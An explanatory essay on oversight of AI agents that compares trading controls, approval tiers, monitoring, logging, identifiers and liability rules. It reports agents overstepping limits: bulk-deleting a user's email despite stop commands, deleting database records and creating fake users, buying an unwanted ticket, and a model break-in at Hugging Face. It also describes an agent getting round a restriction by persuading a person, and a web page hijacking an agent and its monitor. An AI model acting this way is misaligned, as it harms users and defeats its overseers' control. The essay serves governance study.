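The rule was already in force then, and Knight paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges of breaking it, according to Mondaq. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists ways firms still fail to comply. Some set limits that make no sense for their business, and a limit too high for any order to reach is as useless as nominal review. Others exempt certain types of order or rely on a vendor's controls without understanding them.

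A limit that is too low can also do harm by blocking a customer who urgently needs to sell. A hard block rejects a suspicious order. FINRA describes a compromise called a soft block, which holds the order until an employee reviews it and records a reason for releasing it.

The rule makes people responsible for the controls without requiring anyone to approve ordinary trades. The broker must keep direct control of them, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule. This division of labor is sensible because a broker has plenty of time to check a limit in advance.

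### Limits and approvals for AI agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, similarly advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and to enforce this through access controls instead of relying on instructions.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an incident that shows instructions can be a weak safeguard. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she terminated the process. If the agent had been able to read her mail but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

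Access controls also have gaps. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) warns that an agent barred from an action might email a person and persuade them to do it. Restricting whom the agent can contact would close that gap, but it would also make the agent less useful.

Even when a system asks for approval at every step, Huang points out, a user could approve 47 operations, each reasonable in itself, without seeing where they were leading. One coding agent deleted 1,206 database records after a series of steps that each looked plausible. A cap on total deletions would have helped, as caps do in trading. But a cap limits only what its designer thought to count. The same agent also created 4,000 fake users, which a cap on deletions would not have prevented.

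Companies can require human approval only for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to undo. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, scores each type of internal IT request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The company's agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as diagnosing a failed connection between programs, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

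Engineers then have more time for each request they review, but the system depends on judging correctly which actions can be reversed. Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but that doesn't undo the disclosure if someone has already read a confidential file. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in software licenses but gives no error rates.

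Waiting periods can make a harmful action reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have spared PocketOS's customers most of the disruption if it had covered the agent's command. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. If a bank holds refusal letters overnight but nobody looks at them, applicants only wait longer.

A company can also release software to a few people first, and IMDA recommends this for agents. Suppose a new version of the large lender's software gets 16 percent of decisions wrong. If it handles 1 percent of the 10,000 daily applications, it makes 16 errors a day instead of 1,600. However, a fault that affects one application in 10,000 would appear about once a day at full scale but once in 100 days during the trial. Other faults appear only once a system is large, such as the queue for remote help that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

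### Which measure would have saved the $1,140?

The traveler whose agent bought a $1,140 ticket to Denver while she slept could have used several of these measures.

| Measure | What would have happened | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $300 limit on the card | The payment fails | A wrong ticket under $300 still goes through |
| Approval before any non-refundable purchase | The agent waits until she wakes up | A cheap fare may sell out overnight |
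| Refundable tickets only | She cancels in the morning | Refundable fares usually cost more |
| Second AI model that checks purchases | It probably flags the price | It costs more to run and may make the same mistake |
| Log of the agent's actions | She finds out what went wrong | The money is already gone |

The card limit is the best value because it costs almost nothing, doesn't depend on the agent understanding her request, and would have prevented the whole loss. It wouldn't stop the agent from buying a $280 ticket for the wrong day, so she should also require the agent to get her approval for non-refundable purchases. Waiting until morning for that approval would probably have cost her little, since the flight was five days away and other airlines had seats for less than $200.

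In a similar example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys a plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have built a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have refused to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

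In the traveler's case, the deployer was probably in the best position to act, because it can require approval by default for every customer, whereas the traveler would have had to foresee the problem herself. In *The Mills Review*, commissioned by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) expects customers to give agents authority in advance, within set limits, and to be able to withdraw it.

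### Noticing patterns

A lender can notice patterns without reading every file. Suppose its officers reread 100 randomly chosen decisions a day. At ten minutes each, this takes about 17 hours, or the work of two officers. Reading all 10,000 of the day's decisions would take 208 officers. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, the two officers will find about two errors a day. If a shared fault raises the rate to 16 percent, they will find about 16 and should quickly realize that something has changed.

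Two officers can therefore provide much of the benefit of early detection. But they do almost nothing for individual applicants, and they may miss a fault that affects only a few people. If the software wrongly refuses ten applicants a day because it can't process their hyphenated surnames, there is about a 10 percent chance that even one of them appears in that day's sample. An officer who sees one odd refusal may not recognize a pattern, so the lender should also examine complaints and unusual cases.

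An AI monitor can read everything an agent does, but Shavit and colleagues note that using the same model for both may at least double the computation required. A smaller monitor needs less computation but may miss more. A malicious web page that takes control of the agent might also take control of the monitor, since both read the same text.

Some patterns are hard to see from inside one company. If ten lenders use the same model and each wrongly refuses a few people a day, none of them may notice. Mills recommends that the FCA develop AI tools to look for such problems across firms.

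Regulators can also require companies to report incidents, as the EU's AI Act does for serious ones. However, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that companies have a reason not to look for problems, because monitoring a system closely produces evidence against them, while barely monitoring it lets them plausibly claim ignorance. Regulators can reduce this incentive by being more lenient with companies that report themselves. Britain's data protection regulator says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond.

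### Finding out what happened and who was behind it

Shavit and colleagues recommend that deployers give users a record of everything an agent has done. Keeping a record slows the agent much less than waiting for human approval does. With simple lending software, the record can also show the reason for a decision, such as a score of 580 when the cutoff was 600.

The decisions of an agent built on a language model are harder to explain. The agent can write out its reasoning, but the text may not reflect how it reached its decision, and any explanation it gives afterwards may be plausible but made up. A log can reliably show what the agent read and did, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it.

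Some software projects require a human who can explain the work. LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for programmers, lets people contribute code written with AI only if they have reviewed it and can answer questions about it. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, consider this stricter than the EU's rules on human oversight, because contributors have to demonstrate their understanding. The requirement also takes reviewers' time, which AI has made scarcer. In February 2026, another open-source project, curl, ended its rewards for reporting security flaws after low-quality AI reports overwhelmed it.

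The injured party also needs to know whom to pursue. In stock trading, brokers trade under an identifier and are legally responsible for everything done under it, including their customers' trades. Shavit and colleagues suggest a similar identifier for AI agents, linked to the person or firm behind them. IMDA recommends that companies tie each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It adds that an agent should not have more permissions than the person who authorizes it.

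Such identifiers work best when the other side can refuse to deal with an anonymous agent. An airline could demand one before selling a ticket, but a hacker's agent won't present one to its victim. Criminals may also forge identifiers, and an agent that creates other agents or acts for several people is hard to tie to one person. Many companies can't yet trace even their own agents to a person. Huang cites a finding that only 28 percent of organizations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor.

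### Keeping someone answerable

Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one "human entity" be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a company, but not the AI system alone. They want somebody always to have a reason to prevent the harm. On this principle, OpenAI would be the obvious candidate to answer for its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because it was running the test.

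Shavit and colleagues' proposal goes further than ordinary negligence law, which leaves victims without compensation if everyone was careful. To find the responsible party, they suggest that developers, deployers and users agree on good practices, so that after a harm, a court or regulator could ask who had departed from them. But if everyone had followed the practices, this method would identify nobody, so the proposal needs a backup rule, such as strict liability for the deployer. Shavit and colleagues say they don't yet have strong recommendations on how to allocate accountability.

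British financial regulation makes named individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, firms assign important parts of the business to FCA-approved managers, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. A manager facing a personal penalty is less likely than a bank facing a fine to treat it as a cost of doing business.

Mills finds that the regime works well when AI only assists or recommends. It is harder to apply when a human only authorizes what the AI has prepared, and hardest when the AI acts alone and the manager may struggle to show meaningful control. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman says the regime will remain unchanged, but expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI and to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

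Naming a manager is probably most useful before anything goes wrong, because it gives one person a strong reason to ask what the spending limit is and who tested it. It doesn't guarantee that somebody will answer for every harm, since a manager who took reasonable steps has done nothing wrong. A manager who lacks the information or authority to control the system could also become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

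Insurance can pay victims even when nobody was careless, as it does for self-driving cars in Britain. But since 2025, some insurers have started excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies. Shared faults make these losses hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. If a company's policy excludes AI and the company can't afford the damages, the victim goes unpaid.

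### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act still relies on people to oversee systems it considers high-risk, such as many that score borrowers, screen job applicants or decide on benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and intervene or stop the system. It doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

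A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to monitor how they work, keep logs, assign competent, trained people to oversee them, and suspend them if there is reason to think they pose a risk.

Manita and Amari note that the Act doesn't define the difference between meaningful oversight and rubber-stamping. Huang adds that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people should oversee single operations or the overall result. A company might therefore comply by having someone watch an agent's individual steps without checking the overall result.

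These duties don't apply yet. For most high-risk uses, an amendment in force since July postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they now start on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Reed and colleagues doubt that overseers will know enough to oversee AI agents well. Regulation usually assumes that a company understands the risks of its own activities and can control them. With an AI agent, the developer may know the model's weaknesses but not how a particular bank will use it, and the bank doesn't know those weaknesses. The AI Act requires developers to document general-purpose models, but this information isn't specific to the bank's use.

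They also argue that supervision after the event no longer controls the risk. Regulators normally investigate a failure, learn its cause and tell other companies how to avoid it. But an agent may act differently the next time and can't reliably explain what it did, so regulators learn little from one failure. They propose that supervisors monitor systems in operation, mostly using other AI systems, and possibly have the power to suspend a system.

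This argument is strongest for harm that is fast and irreversible, such as a deleted database, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that regulators can't learn from past failures. Reed and colleagues themselves warn that agents built on similar models may converge on the same behavior, and an investigator can find, by comparing cases, errors that many agents share. Michigan's review of its fraud findings came too late for many people, but it revealed which kinds of decision had gone wrong.

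Their proposal to extend duties up the supply chain is more convincing, because the bank can't retrain the model. One way is to regulate the contract. The FCA already requires financial firms to obtain information and access from the companies they outsource work to, and this has led suppliers to offer special terms for the industry. Another is to supervise suppliers directly. Britain's Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, which puts its services to the industry under regulators' oversight.

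Both approaches have limits. AI developers may refuse to promise much about behavior they can't predict. Many are based outside Britain, so their governments may object to British supervision. A developer with customers in 50 countries could face 50 sets of rules. Reed and colleagues concede that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret what suppliers tell them.

### Discretion and mercy

None of these measures replaces human discretion. A spending limit would stop the traveler's agent from paying $310 for the only flight that would get her to a funeral on time. A human assistant who knew why she was traveling would probably buy the ticket or wake her. An audit can confirm that a lender applied its rule correctly to someone whose debts came from a child's medical treatment, but not whether the lender should make an exception.

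Legislators can write some mercy into the rules, for instance by reducing the penalty for a first mistake. This is fairer in one respect than relying on a sympathetic official, because it helps everyone in the same position. But such rules cover only situations that somebody anticipated. Michigan's caseworkers had shown restraint without a written rule, so there was none for a programmer to copy.

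A language model could read an applicant's letter and recommend an exception, perhaps more consistently than a tired officer. It still couldn't satisfy people who believe whoever judges them should be subject to the same laws they are. For them, the only substitute is another human with the time to listen and the authority to make an exception. A right of appeal can give them access to such a person, but only if they know they can appeal.
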